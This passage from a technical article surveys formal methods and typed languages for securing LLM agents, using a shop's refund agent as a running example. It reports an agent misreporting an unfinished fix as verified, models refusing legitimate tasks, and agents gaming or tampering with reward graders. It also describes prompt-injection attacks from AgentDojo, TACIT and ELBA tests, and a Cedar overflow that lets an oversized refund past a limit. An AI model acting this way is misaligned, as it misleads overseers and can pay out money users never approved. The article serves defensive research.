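axiom llmExec (step : Step) (before : Env) (h : step.pre before) :
  ∃ after, step.post before after
```

This statement doesn't mention the model and requires only that some suitable state `after` exists. If a step's postcondition is achievable, the statement is true no matter what the model does. If the postcondition is impossible, the statement is false, but Lean accepts it anyway because axioms need no proof. Someone could define a step whose postcondition is that a refund both was and wasn't paid, apply the axiom to it, and prove any proposition. The axiom therefore can't support a guarantee about what an agent will do, but the errors in the previous examples are still real, since a field that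 no step produces is missing with or without the axiom.

A sounder design makes the assumption a premise about every outcome the model might actually produce. Here is the middle of the refund workflow:

```lean
theorem refundAllowed
    (State : Type) (lookUp judge : State → State → Prop)
    (hasId owned payable : State → Prop)
    (codeOK  : ∀ s t, hasId s → lookUp s t → owned t)
    (modelOK : ∀ s t, owned s → judge s t → payable t) :
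    ∀ s t u, hasId s → lookUp s t → judge t u → payable u :=
  fun s t u h looked judged => modelOK t u (codeOK s t h looked) judged
```

`lookUp s t` means that the lookup can take the agent from state `s` to state `t`, and `judge` does the same for the model's decision. Under the theorem's two premises, every run through both steps ends with a refund that may be paid. The last line is the whole proof, and it chains those premises together.

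A programmer can prove `codeOK` from the lookup's code and a description of the database, but nobody can prove `modelOK`, because `payable` includes the condition that the shop's policy allows the refund. If an email leads the model to approve a fraudulent claim, `modelOK` is false and the theorem no longer applies to the agent.

Developers can make the premise smaller by checking part of it in code. The scaffolding can compare the amount with the order total before paying, as `tryPay` did with the budget, so that only the judgement about the claim depends on the model. Much of a typical workflow seems checkable in this way. In the workflows that Wang and colleagues reviewed, a program could check 1,302 of the 1,460 conditions, and the other 158 needed a model's judgement. Their system runs these checks on the record of a finished run to find the step that failed, but a shop would have to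 run them before paying.

Measured error rates can also replace the premise. Suppose a workflow has *n* model steps, and step *i* breaks its contract with probability at most εᵢ when its precondition holds. Then the probability that at least one step breaks its contract is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ, whether or not the errors are independent. For two model steps with error rates of 1% and 2%, the theorem's conclusion fails in at most 3% of runs. This bound is only as reliable as the measured rates, and rates measured on ordinary emails don't apply to emails an attacker writes to make a step fail.

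### Do verified workflows work better?

Wang and colleagues tested whether passing verification predicts success. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows and their contracts, then randomly selected three that passed and three that failed for each of two benchmarks. Five other models ran the selected workflows on 50 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing real software, and on 100 questions from ELAIP-Bench, which test understanding of AI papers.

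| | Passed verification | Failed verification | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 58.27% | 43.47% | 14.80 points |
| ELAIP-Bench | 36.60% | 27.53% | 9.07 points |

The average difference was 11.94 percentage points, and every model did better with the passing workflows on both benchmarks. But each benchmark had only six workflows, so one or two unusually good or bad ones could account for much of the gap. On the software problems, the passing workflows also tended to have more precise variables and better retry loops. A carefully written workflow may both pass verification and solve more problems, even if the specific defects that verification finds do little harm.

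A smaller experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Wang and colleagues took the failing workflow that ran each step in a fresh conversation and changed it so that the steps shared one. The repaired workflow passed verification, and its success rate rose from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5. They also repaired a workflow for the paper questions so that it sent the reasons for its judgements to the final step, and GLM-5's score rose from 22% to 43%. These results suggest that verification finds defects that affect performance, although they come from only two workflows.

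Verification also seems to find defects that a model misses when it reads the same workflow. On the software tasks, GPT-5.5 gave the three passing workflows scores of 2, 0 and 8, and the three failing ones 4, 5 and 8. Its ratings of the paper-reading workflows agreed better with verification. Wang and colleagues found that the model often overlooked what information each step had access to.

None of this tests LLMExec, and the success rates show how often it can't be relied on. Workflows that passed verification still failed on about 42% of the software problems. In one of those failures, GPT-5.2 treated its fix as verified while tests were still failing. The step's contract required a verified fix, so its postcondition was false, but the rest of the workflow ran as if it were true.

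### Plans that come with a proof

Lean4Agent checks a workflow that stays the same from task to task. An agent can also write a new plan for each request and have a checker examine it before anything runs. This idea goes back to proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program from an untrusted source arrives with a proof that it is safe. The recipient doesn't have to trust the program's author, because checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard.

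In 2019 Christopher Schwaab, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and colleagues applied this to conventional AI planners in *Proof-Carrying Plans*. These planners take a starting state, a goal and a list of actions with preconditions and effects, and search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Their system, written in the proof assistant Agda, turns the planning problem into a type and the plan into a function. By the Curry–Howard correspondence, the function has that type only if the plan solves the problem. If paying a refund requires first confirming who owns the order, a plan that skips the confirmation would not type-check. In 2020 Alasdair Hill, Komendantskaya and Ronald Petrick added a logic for such plans, a proof in Agda that the logic is sound, and a library that automatically converts plans into Agda proofs.

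These proofs also assume that an action always has its stated effect when its precondition holds, as it does in the planner's description. In practice, a database lookup can time out, and a payment can go through twice. LLMExec extends this assumption to model calls, whose effects are much harder to predict.

Erik Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026, proposes proof-carrying plans for language models. Meijer compares prompt injection to older attacks on databases, in which text that should have been data ran as a command. The remedy is to have the model write the whole plan before it sees any data, with names standing for results that don't exist yet. A small trusted checker then decides whether the plan may run. For the refund agent, the plan might be:

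```
text   = readEmail(email)
id     = extractOrderId(text)     -- model call without tools
order  = confirmOwner(id)         -- stops unless the sender owns it
amount = min(order.itemPrice, order.paid)
payRefund(order, amount)
```

Because the plan refunds the smaller of the price and the payment, the checker can prove that no refund exceeds the payment without knowing either amount. If the plan took the refund amount from the email instead, no such proof would exist, and the model would have to add a comparison. A checker of this kind can also follow labels through a plan to see whether a secret reaches an outgoing message, and examine the order of the calls. Meijer's proposal has an open-source implementation.

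As in CaMeL, an email can't add steps to a plan that the model wrote before reading it. A proof also guarantees that the plan obeys the policy, even if the planner made a mistake or an attacker controlled it.

### What it costs to plan before reading

A plan written in advance can respond only to situations that the planner foresaw. The plan above handles one order per email. If a customer writes about two, the second order gets no refund, and if the customer wants to change a delivery address, the plan fails altogether. The planner can add loops and branches for common cases, but each needs its own proof. Some tasks can't be planned this way. In one, for example, Garby and colleagues' banking agent had to follow payment instructions in a file.

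An agent can instead read the email and then write a second plan. The checker can apply the same policy to that plan, so every payment still has to satisfy it. But the email can now influence which permitted steps the agent takes, for example by getting it to refund all three recent orders instead of only the duplicate. The checker must also account for what the first plan already did. If it gave the second plan a fresh $100 budget, the agent could exceed the limit by replanning.

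Proving that a plan is safe doesn't show that it is useful. A plan with no steps breaks no rules, but it doesn't refund the customer. Proving that a plan also achieves its goal requires stating the goal formally, which is easy for "order 1042 has been refunded" and difficult for "the customer's complaint has been dealt with properly".

### Turning a written policy into a gate

All these methods need a formal policy, but most organizations have one written in English. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a written policy into a gate, a piece of code that allows or blocks each tool call. A language model reads the policy several times and proposes rules, and the compiler discards those that appear in too few readings. Ordinary code then checks the remaining rules and builds the gate. While the agent runs, the gate makes each decision in microseconds without calling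 a model. It relies on tool results and what the user wrote, never on the agent's own claims.

The checking stage was essential. The model turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have proceeded. Another rule required the user's confirmation before read-only actions such as checking a flight's status. NOMOS detects such defects by comparing each rule with the tool descriptions, for instance to check whether a rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it. It repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. A much larger model made some of the same kinds of mistake.

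A rule can pass these checks and still block legitimate work. Yu and colleagues therefore replay the rules on recordings of an agent that ran without a gate. In a domain they used for development, one rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool in runs where the agent completed its task.

Yu and colleagues tested the gates on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with an open-weight model of 26 billion parameters as the agent. Without a gate, 234 of the 353 airline calls that changed data broke the policy. With one, 3 of 116 did. For the retailer, violations fell from 188 of 611 calls to 40 of 582. Task success did not fall, and the airline agent was more consistent across repeated attempts. The counts cover only the clauses that the researchers had encoded as a reference, so they don't measure compliance with the whole policy document.

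In a separate set of banking tests, no attacks succeeded when the agent had the gate, compared with 46.5% when it didn't. This was mainly due to a rule that allows payments only to accounts the user has named or paid before. The rule also blocks some genuine payments. When a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the account number appears only in the file, so the gate refuses the real payee's account as well as the attacker's. On tasks without attacks, the agent's success rate was 70.8% with the gate and 79.2% without it, but there were so few tasks that this difference could be due to chance.

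In NOMOS, a "verified" rule has passed checks showing that it can function, but it has not been proved to match the clause it came from. In one travel test, a compiled rule was weaker than its clause and let an attacker's calendar entry through. VeriGuard, another system that Yu and colleagues discuss, goes further by proving that its policy code satisfies a formal contract. But someone has to write a contract for every policy, and the contract may misstate the clause, just as a rule can.

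### Cedar and its formal model

A gate also needs a program that applies the rules correctly. Amazon's policy language Cedar has a formal model in Lean for this purpose. Amazon uses Cedar to control access in ordinary applications and also to check agents' tool calls, and Yu and colleagues cite work that translates agents' instructions into Cedar automatically. The refund agent's rules could look like this, with amounts in cents:

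```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)
when { resource.owner == context.sender };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)
when { context.refundedToday + context.amount > 10000 };
```

The first rule permits refunds on the sender's own orders, and the second forbids any that would take the day's total above $100. Cedar's developers have proved in Lean that a request is denied unless some rule permits it, and that any `forbid` rule that applies to a request overrides every `permit`. They have also proved that rules accepted by Cedar's validator, which checks them against a description of the application's data, are free of most kinds of run-time error.

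The program that makes the decisions is written in Rust for speed, so the developers compare it with the Lean model on millions of random inputs. In 2024 they reported that the proofs had exposed 4 bugs in the validator and that random testing had found 21 more in various parts of Cedar. Cedar has no loops, which makes its policies easy to analyze. For instance, a solver can determine whether a new version of a policy permits any request that the old version denied.

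Proofs about Cedar don't guarantee that a particular policy is correct, and the two rules above contain a mistake. Cedar's integers have 64 bits, so an addition causes an error if the sum is too large, and the validator doesn't rule this out. Cedar ignores a rule that ends in an error. If the shop has already paid a refund that day and the model requests one of 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 cents, the addition fails, Cedar ignores the `forbid` rule, and the `permit` rule lets the request through. The shop can fix this by moving the limit into the `permit` rule. Cedar then ignores the `permit` rule when the addition fails, and denies the refund.

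## Do typed agents resist attacks and still finish their tasks?

The shop's refund agent would be perfectly secure if it refused every request, so a security test means little unless it also counts finished tasks. Researchers have measured both security and task completion for TACIT, ELBA and Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda. They also compared these systems with CaMeL.

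### What the benchmarks measure

Most of the security results come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which sets 97 tasks in four simulated environments: an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It also gives an attacker goals, such as sending money to a stranger's account, and places matching injections in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads. Combining tasks and goals gives 629 test cases. After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts and the agent's answer to see whether the user or the attacker got what they wanted. The designers did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

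τ²-bench has no attackers. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, test whether an agent can serve a customer, played by a second model, under the rules of a business. There are 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, many of them close to the work of the refund agent. As *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains, a run in these two domains passes if the database ends in the right state and the agent has told the customer everything required. A pass doesn't show that the agent followed the rules on the way, as Sikaroudi's unconfirmed bookings demonstrated. The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues found errors by the customer in 40% of the retail conversations they examined, and critical errors in 12%.

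### TACIT's leak test

AgentDojo counts an attack as successful if the agent takes the action the attacker wanted, whether or not that reveals a secret. Odersky and colleagues therefore built their own test for leaks. Their agent works on a software project that includes a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with each of 10 injections, for 120 trials. Some injections are disguised as system messages, some pass the secrets off as test data, and some include code for reading the secret files. In another 11 trials, the user is the attacker and either asks for secrets directly or poses as somebody entitled to them.

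Each model went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in the `Classified` wrapper and once with the secrets as ordinary strings:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials without a leak, wrapped secrets | 100% | 100% |
| Trials without a leak, plain strings | 98.5% | 91.6% |
| Legitimate tasks completed, wrapped secrets | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed, plain strings | 83.3% | 88.3% |

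Without the wrapper, hostile users succeeded more often than injections. Sonnet leaked nothing in the 120 injection trials, but 2 of the 11 hostile users succeeded against it. MiniMax leaked in 3 of the 120 trials, and 8 of the 11 hostile users succeeded. With the wrapper, the choice of model made no difference to security, which is useful to a company that may switch to a cheaper model.

With the wrapper, the agents could still work with secrets by passing the text to the trusted model. They did this to summarize a confidential incident report and to anonymize staff reviews. Sonnet's higher completion rate with the wrapper may be an artefact of the setup. Without the wrapper, Sonnet often ran out of time or turns, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task.

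Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on all four AgentDojo environments with two models. Only one of 1,926 trials was scored as a successful attack. In that trial, the user had asked to book a hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the first hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but also quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo counts the attack as successful if the answer contains the name of the attacker's hotel. According to Garby and colleagues, the same scoring rule produced one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation.

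TACIT's near-perfect score is probably due in large part to keeping injections away from the model that writes the programs. In this version, many functions that read outside text, such as emails, web pages and hotel reviews, return it in the `Classified` wrapper. That text never reaches the model, so an injection in it can't change the plan.

### ELBA's worst-case test

Newer models resist AgentDojo's standard attacks without help from types. Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA and CaMeL on the Slack tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT 5.4. All four models resisted all 105 combinations of task and injection, under three styles of attack, even with the security policies off, so these results can't show whether the policies work. Stronger attacks exist. Zhou and colleagues point out that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, consistently got past GPT-5.5's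 defences.

They therefore ran a second test that assumed the injection had already succeeded. Whenever a sub-agent received text containing an injection, a modified version of ELBA removed the real task from its prompt and left only the attacker's text. The sub-agent then had nothing to follow except the attacker's instructions. Each model went through the 105 combinations seven times, for a total of 735 runs:

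| Model | Attacks resisted without policies | Attacks resisted with policies | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The policies stopped every attack, according to a corrected count. AgentDojo's code had scored 29 of the 2,940 runs as successful attacks only because the agent opened a fixed web address. Zhou and colleagues checked all 29 by hand and found no violation. Their policies let the agent open the address but block requests that could carry private data to it.

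With policies, the task completion rate fell by 23 to 33 percentage points. However, the rate without policies overstates how well the agent did. With Opus 4.7, the unprotected agent completed 523 tasks but resisted only 425 attacks. In at least 98 runs, it therefore did both what the user asked and what the attacker wanted, and a user who checked only the requested result would not have noticed the attack.

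### Two fraudulent payments by Randori

Randori writes a program for each task before it reads any outside data. It first tries the program on an artificial bank whose responses it can trust, so it can correct errors without its conversation becoming untrusted. It then runs the program on the benchmark's accounts. Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with nine injections each, three times with each of three models. The attacker succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs.

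Both runs used GPT-5.2 and the banking test described earlier, in which an attacker replaces a file of payment instructions. Randori's program had endorsed the file's contents as trusted, so they passed the payment tool's label check and the tool made the payment. The noninterference theorem permits this outcome because of the endorsement.

To stop the payment, the agent would have had to judge from the text that the request was fraudulent. The label recorded only where the text came from, so a genuine bill in the same file would have had the same label.

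### Why an attack rate neither proves nor refutes a guarantee

A perfect benchmark score doesn't prove that a defence will stop every attack. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is easy to build a defence that stops a particular attack but fails against a new one, so they designed AgentDojo to let researchers add attacks aimed at each defence.

Many of the existing test cases are also easy. Garby and colleagues report that in 97 of the 144 banking combinations, the attack requires a tool that a program for the user's task would never call, so writing the program in advance is usually enough to stop it. With two of the three models, Randori resisted the other 47 in every repetition. At 95% confidence, a perfect score on 47 cases shows only that the resistance rate is above about 92%.

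A successful attack doesn't necessarily refute the guarantee either. The quoted hotel review, the opened web address and the endorsed payment all counted against a system, but none broke a rule that the system enforces. A single program that TACIT's compiler accepted and that then printed a wrapped secret would refute the guarantee, regardless of the average score.

Tests are still useful because they exercise the actual software. The 262 leak-free trials with wrapped secrets are some evidence that TACIT's compiler and library work together as intended, though nobody has yet proved this. But the scores also depend on the scoring software. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a version of AgentDojo in the US government's data catalogue, fixes bugs in the original tasks and removes some low-quality ones.

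### What the policies cost

When a customer deserves a refund and doesn't get one, the policy may have blocked the payment because the order number came from an email, the program may have failed to compile, or the model may have treated the email as suspicious and refused to act. These failures have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

Turning the policies off and on shows how much they cost. These are results without attacks:

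| Agent and test | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|
| ELBA, 21 Slack tasks | 14 to 18 | 8 to 10 |
| CaMeL, the same Slack tasks | 13 to 17 | 4 to 6 |
| CaMeL, 48 banking runs | 32 to 34 | 18 |
| Randori, 48 banking runs | not tested | 31 to 36 |

Across the four models, ELBA failed three to seven of the Slack tasks with policies off, mostly because the model refused to do them. Turning the policies on caused another six to eight failures. With three of the four models, the policies caused more failures than refusals did.

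A better model may run into fewer refusals, but it can't complete a task if every way of doing it breaks the policy. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's reduction in completed tasks as comparatively modest and says the reduction should shrink as models get better at planning. Newer results suggest otherwise. CaMeL's policies cut the number of tasks it completed from 16 to 6 with Opus 4.8 in Zhou and colleagues' runs, and from 32 to 18 with GPT-5.2 in Garby and colleagues' runs. A better planner can avoid mixing untrusted data into sensitive calls unnecessarily, but many of these tasks seem to require it.

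When both systems enforced policies, ELBA completed about twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL, helped by its ability to write new programs after reading data. Writing new programs takes time, and ELBA ran for about three times as long. The runs without attacks covered only 21 tasks, so chance could explain some of the differences between the systems. The set of runs with attacks was larger, and the differences there were too big to be due to chance. When both systems used GPT 5.4 with policies off, ELBA had no clear advantage.

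Randori's advantage over CaMeL reflects a more permissive policy as well as a different design. With its checks always on, Randori completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with no checks. But it enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, and its programs may endorse untrusted data as trusted. When Garby and colleagues removed that option, successful runs fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

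With the stronger of the two models Odersky and colleagues tested, TACIT completed 52.9% of AgentDojo's office tasks, compared with a published 81.4% for CaMeL, and 47.6% of its Slack tasks, compared with 68.6%. They nonetheless describe the two systems' completion rates as comparable. The conditions in CaMeL's published runs may have been easier. Its Slack score is far above the 21% to 29% that Zhou and colleagues measured under attack with CaMeL's policies on, and within the 52% to 80% they measured with the policies off.

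### What the typed language costs

τ²-bench isolates the cost of the language better, because the test adds no security policy. Odersky and colleagues compared agents that make ordinary tool calls with agents that write typed Scala, and averaged ten runs of each task:

| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, Scala | Retail, tool calls | Retail, Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
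| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

The Scala agents did better in every comparison, by 0.8 to 3.7 points. Odersky and colleagues credit the compiler's error messages and the structured results that the typed tools return. The smallest gain is less than half of one airline task, so it could easily be noise. The larger gains may also come from writing programs, typed or not, because no agents in the comparisons wrote untyped code. These results give no sign that typed Scala made customer-service agents worse.

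On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software repair problems from real projects, MiniMax M2.5 solved 43.3% with ordinary tools and 41.7% through TACIT, a difference of five problems. Programmers usually do such work with shell commands, which are more awkward to express through TACIT's typed functions.

Compile errors rarely delayed the agents much. In the τ²-bench runs, between 0.32% and 7.93% of the Scala snippets needed a retry, depending on the model and the domain, and those snippets needed 1.06 to 1.39 retries on average. Once the system has warmed up, checking a snippet takes less than a second, so most of the delay from a retry comes from asking the model for a new version. In ELBA's AgentDojo runs, retries took up 3.4% of the time.

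Many of the errors had nothing to do with safety. A common one would affect the refund agent directly:

```scala
s"We have refunded $40"     // rejected
s"We have refunded $$40"    // accepted
```

In this kind of Scala string, a dollar sign introduces a variable, so code must contain two dollar signs to print one, and models often write only one.

The security measures make some errors harder to fix. If a function fails while processing a wrapped secret, TACIT hides the error message. The program then seems to the model to have succeeded, but the user sees an empty answer. The instructions for TACIT's AgentDojo agents therefore tell the model to return a message such as "No matching transaction" instead of letting the function fail.

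Typed agents can also make fewer mistakes and use fewer model calls. Zhou and colleagues ran ELBA's bibliography agent on 100 topics and compared it with an ordinary agent that searched the web and wrote the citations itself. The ordinary agent got the authors, year or DOI wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations. ELBA's agent made no such mistakes in 925 citations, because its types allow only entries fetched from the DBLP database. The ordinary agent also used about four times as many model calls and 65 times as much input text.

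### How well models write typed functional code

Models have seen much less Haskell, OCaml and Scala than Python or Java. Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Perish or Flourish?*, gave GPT-5 the same 721 programming puzzles in four languages:

| Language | Solved | Failed to compile |
|---|---|---|
| Haskell | 42.3% | 24.3% |
| OCaml | 52.2% | 13.7% |
| Scala | 58.4% | 9.3% |
| Java | 61.1% | 4.6% |

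These figures probably overstate the difficulty for current agents. GPT-5 is no longer a recent model, and Lang and colleagues switched off its reasoning and scored only its first attempt. An agent can reason, read the compiler's message and try again. It also mostly writes short programs that call a few tools, which are easier than algorithm puzzles. This may be why TACIT's snippets failed to compile far less often than the Haskell and OCaml solutions here.

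Models also seem relatively good at fixing syntax and type errors. In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026), models tested on OCaml exercises did about 5% better at this than at fixing logical errors or writing programs from a description.

With recent models, the choice of programming language mainly affects how many tokens agents use. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) compared five models on problems of matched difficulty in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. The agents were effective in a variety of languages, but their token use varied greatly. In unfamiliar languages, they repeatedly produced programs that didn't compile.

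InfoQ's *Dynamic Languages Faster and Cheaper in 13-Language Claude Code Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 600 runs by Yusuke Endoh, a developer of the Ruby language. Ruby, Python and JavaScript were the fastest and cheapest, while statically typed languages took 1.4 to 2.6 times as long and cost correspondingly more. The languages differ in more than their types, but Endoh also tested Python and Ruby with type checkers added. According to daily.dev, adding the checkers alone made the runs 1.6 to 3.2 times slower, largely because the model spent more tokens on thinking. Only three runs failed, two in Rust and one in Haskell.

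But strict types don't always go with poor results. On *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), GPT 5.5 solved 93% of the Rust problems and 78% of the Python ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 also did better in Rust. *RepoLaunch* (2026) found Rust the hardest language it tested, and suggests that success may depend on how much code in each language the models trained on. The problems differ between languages, so neither ranking isolates the effect of types. None of these comparisons includes Lean. Models have formalized agent software in Lean, but that doesn't show how their Lean compares with their Python when they have to write a tool-calling program in a few seconds.

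### The cost of adopting types

TACIT's reusable code is about 1,000 lines of Scala, including the capability library, the `Classified` wrapper and the connection to the trusted model. Its developers had to understand capture checking, but a team that adopts TACIT can reuse the code. The team also needs a typed facade, a file that describes its own tools and data to the compiler. For the airline and retail domains of τ²-bench, each facade took a few hundred lines, about as many as the untyped tool descriptions it replaced. An agent can draft the facade from the existing descriptions, and a person can review it before the system goes live.

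ELBA requires a larger change because the scaffolding has to be written in Haskell too. LLMbda requires its own language, which no model has been trained on. Garby and colleagues think this and the language's lack of built-in error handling may explain some of Randori's failures.

A facade copied from existing descriptions adds little protection, so the shop would also have to design narrower tools such as the till, label each source of data, and decide which values from an email a program may endorse. Making these decisions takes time that the line counts don't include, and it requires people who know how the shop handles refunds as well as people who know Scala.

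## What can types and proofs guarantee about reward code?

The shop could train its refund agent on old tickets, using reward code to score each attempt. That code might miscalculate the score, the agent might tamper with it, or the score might reward behaviour the shop doesn't want. Types can rule out many miscalculations and some kinds of tampering, but they can't show that a correctly calculated score rewards good work.

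### Calculating the score correctly

Suppose the score is the percentage of tickets that the agent closes without a complaint. In Lean, the code might be:

```lean
structure Score where
  percent : Nat
  bounded : percent ≤ 100

def score (good total : Nat) (pos : 0 < total) (ok : good ≤ total) : Score :=
  ⟨100 * good / total, Nat.div_le_of_le_mul (by omega)⟩
```

Every `Score` contains a proof that it is at most 100, so a bug can't produce a score of 5,000 that outweighs everything else in training. The last line calculates the percentage and proves the bound with `omega`, an automatic procedure for arithmetic. The argument `ok` also catches the common mistake of swapping the two counts, because the programmer would then have to prove that the total is no larger than the number of good tickets, which is usually false.

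By default, Lean accepts only total functions, which return a result for every input, but that result may still be a poor one. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so without the argument `pos`, an agent that received no tickets would score 0, as if it had failed them all. With `pos`, the calling code has to rule out an empty list first.

Types can also keep units apart. If the shop subtracts a penalty for the cost of refunds, the code needs to know whether 4,000 means cents or dollars:

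```haskell
newtype Cents   = Cents Int
newtype Dollars = Dollars Int

costPenalty :: Dollars -> Points
```

Passing an amount in cents to `costPenalty` is now a type error. With plain integers, the same mistake would make the penalty 100 times too large, and the agent might learn never to pay a refund.

Because the reward code is pure, a developer can rerun it on a transcript with a surprising score to find out where the score came from. This doesn't work if the code calls an online reward model, whose answers may vary between calls or change when the provider updates the model.

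A function that gives every transcript 100 would satisfy all these types. To exclude it, the programmer has to state what the score should be and prove that the code computes that score. For a simple percentage, the statement is almost the same as the code, so the proof adds little. A proof is more useful when the code is complicated, for instance because it processes thousands of transcripts in parallel.

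### Keeping the agent away from the grader

Some training tasks ask the agent for a program, which a grader then runs on test cases. If the program runs with the same access as the grader, it may be able to change its score without doing the task any better. Purity and hidden constructors can prevent this:

```haskell
module Grader (Score, grade) where

newtype Score = MakeScore Int

grade :: [TestCase] -> (Email -> Order -> Decision) -> Score
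```

The agent submits a function of the type in brackets. Because the function is pure, it can't write files, contact a service or alter the grader's variables. It can't forge a score either, because the module doesn't export `MakeScore`. `grade` passes the function the email and the order from each test case but not the expected decision, so the function can't look up the answers. As with ELBA, the compiler has to restrict the submitted code to Safe Haskell.

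A pure function can still run forever or stop with an error. A practical grader therefore sets a time limit and counts any failure as a wrong answer, so `grade` itself needs `IO`.

This method doesn't work when the task is to change what the grader will read. An agent that repairs software has to edit files and run commands, and the grader inspects the same files afterwards. Types can't forbid those edits, because the task requires them, so the protection has to come from the operating system. For example, the developer can copy the finished files to a separate machine and run tests there that the agent never had access to.

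A transcript also mixes what the agent wrote with what actually happened. Types can keep these apart:

```haskell
data Event = Said Text | Observed ToolResult
```

If only the scaffolding can make a `ToolResult`, the agent can't pass off the sentence "I have paid the refund" as a receipt from the payment service. The reward code can then count only observed receipts. This protects less when the agent controls what a tool returns, for example because it wrote the file the tool reads.

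### The agent that refunds everybody

Suppose 70 of the 100 tickets in the training set are genuine claims. One agent pays 50 of them and wrongly declines the other 20, and those 20 customers complain. It declines all 30 unjustified claims with an explanation that the customers accept. It has handled 80 tickets correctly and scores 0.8. A second agent refunds everybody, so nobody complains and it scores 1.0.

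The reward code has done exactly what its author wrote. The score is within its bounds, the units are right, and neither agent has tampered with anything. Lean can even prove that the second agent is optimal:

```lean
theorem refundAllIsOptimal (other : Score) :
    other.percent ≤ (score 100 100 (by decide) (by decide)).percent :=
  other.bounded
```

The theorem states that an agent that closes 100 out of 100 tickets without a complaint gets the highest possible score. Its whole proof is `other.bounded`, the field meant to protect training from absurd scores.

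The shop could subtract a penalty, with weight *w*, for unjustified refunds. The agent that refunds everybody then scores 1 − 0.3*w*, and the careful agent still scores 0.8. The careful agent wins by 0.8 to 0.7 when *w* is 1, but loses by 0.85 to 0.8 when *w* is 0.5. The two tie when *w* is two thirds, and the type checker accepts weights on either side of that.

To apply the penalty, the shop also needs a way to judge which refunds were unjustified. If it uses a reward model, the agent may learn to describe unjustified refunds in a way that the model scores as justified. The agent could also still raise its score by making complaints harder to submit, unless the shop anticipates that too.

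### Proofs that a method finds the best policy

Several projects have proved that a planning or learning method finds the best policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. "Best" is always defined by a reward function that somebody supplies.

Botta, Jansson and Ionescu developed a framework for such problems in Idris, a language with dependent types. *Sequential decision problems, dependent types and generic solutions* (2016) calls it the most important advantage of such languages that the specification, the program and the correctness proof can all be in one language. A user of the framework describes the problem with functions that include these two:

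```idris
next   : (t : Nat) -> (x : X t) -> Y t x -> M (X (S t))
reward : (t : Nat) -> (x : X t) -> Y t x -> X (S t) -> Val
```

`X t` is the type of possible states at step `t`, and `Y t x` is the type of actions available in state `x`. If the state records that nobody has checked who owns an order, `Y t x` can exclude payment, and a policy that pays anyway won't type-check. `M` describes uncertainty about the next state, for example as a list of possibilities or a probability distribution. `reward` can be any function of the right type.

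The framework solves these problems by backward induction, which Richard Bellman introduced in 1957. It finds the best action for every state at the last step, then uses those results to find the best action at the step before, and so on back to the start. The user also supplies a measure, which turns the possible total rewards into one number, such as their expected value or the worst case.

The original proof showed that backward induction maximizes a certain value function. Brede and Botta (2020), in *On the Correctness of Monadic Backward Induction*, point out that this function is itself part of the algorithm. They define a correct solution as one that maximizes the measure of the total reward over all the ways events could unfold, and show that for some measures the algorithm doesn't find it. Their proof of correctness needs three conditions:

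- The measure of a single certain outcome is that outcome.
- Measuring the outcomes in stages gives the same result as measuring them all at once.
- Adding a fixed reward to every outcome raises the measure by the same amount.

A plain average over a list of outcomes breaks the condition about stages. Suppose an action leads either to a total of 1 or to a situation where the total may be 3 or 5. The average of the three totals is 3. Backward induction works in stages, so it first replaces 3 and 5 with their average, 4, then averages 1 and 4 to get 2.5. Backward induction could therefore reject the best action. The expected value satisfies all three conditions because it weights each outcome by its probability.

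This is a good example of what formal proof can do for reward calculations. The original framework had accepted some of the faulty measures. But the three conditions allow a reward of 1 for every ticket without a complaint.

### CertRL and the reward that cancels out

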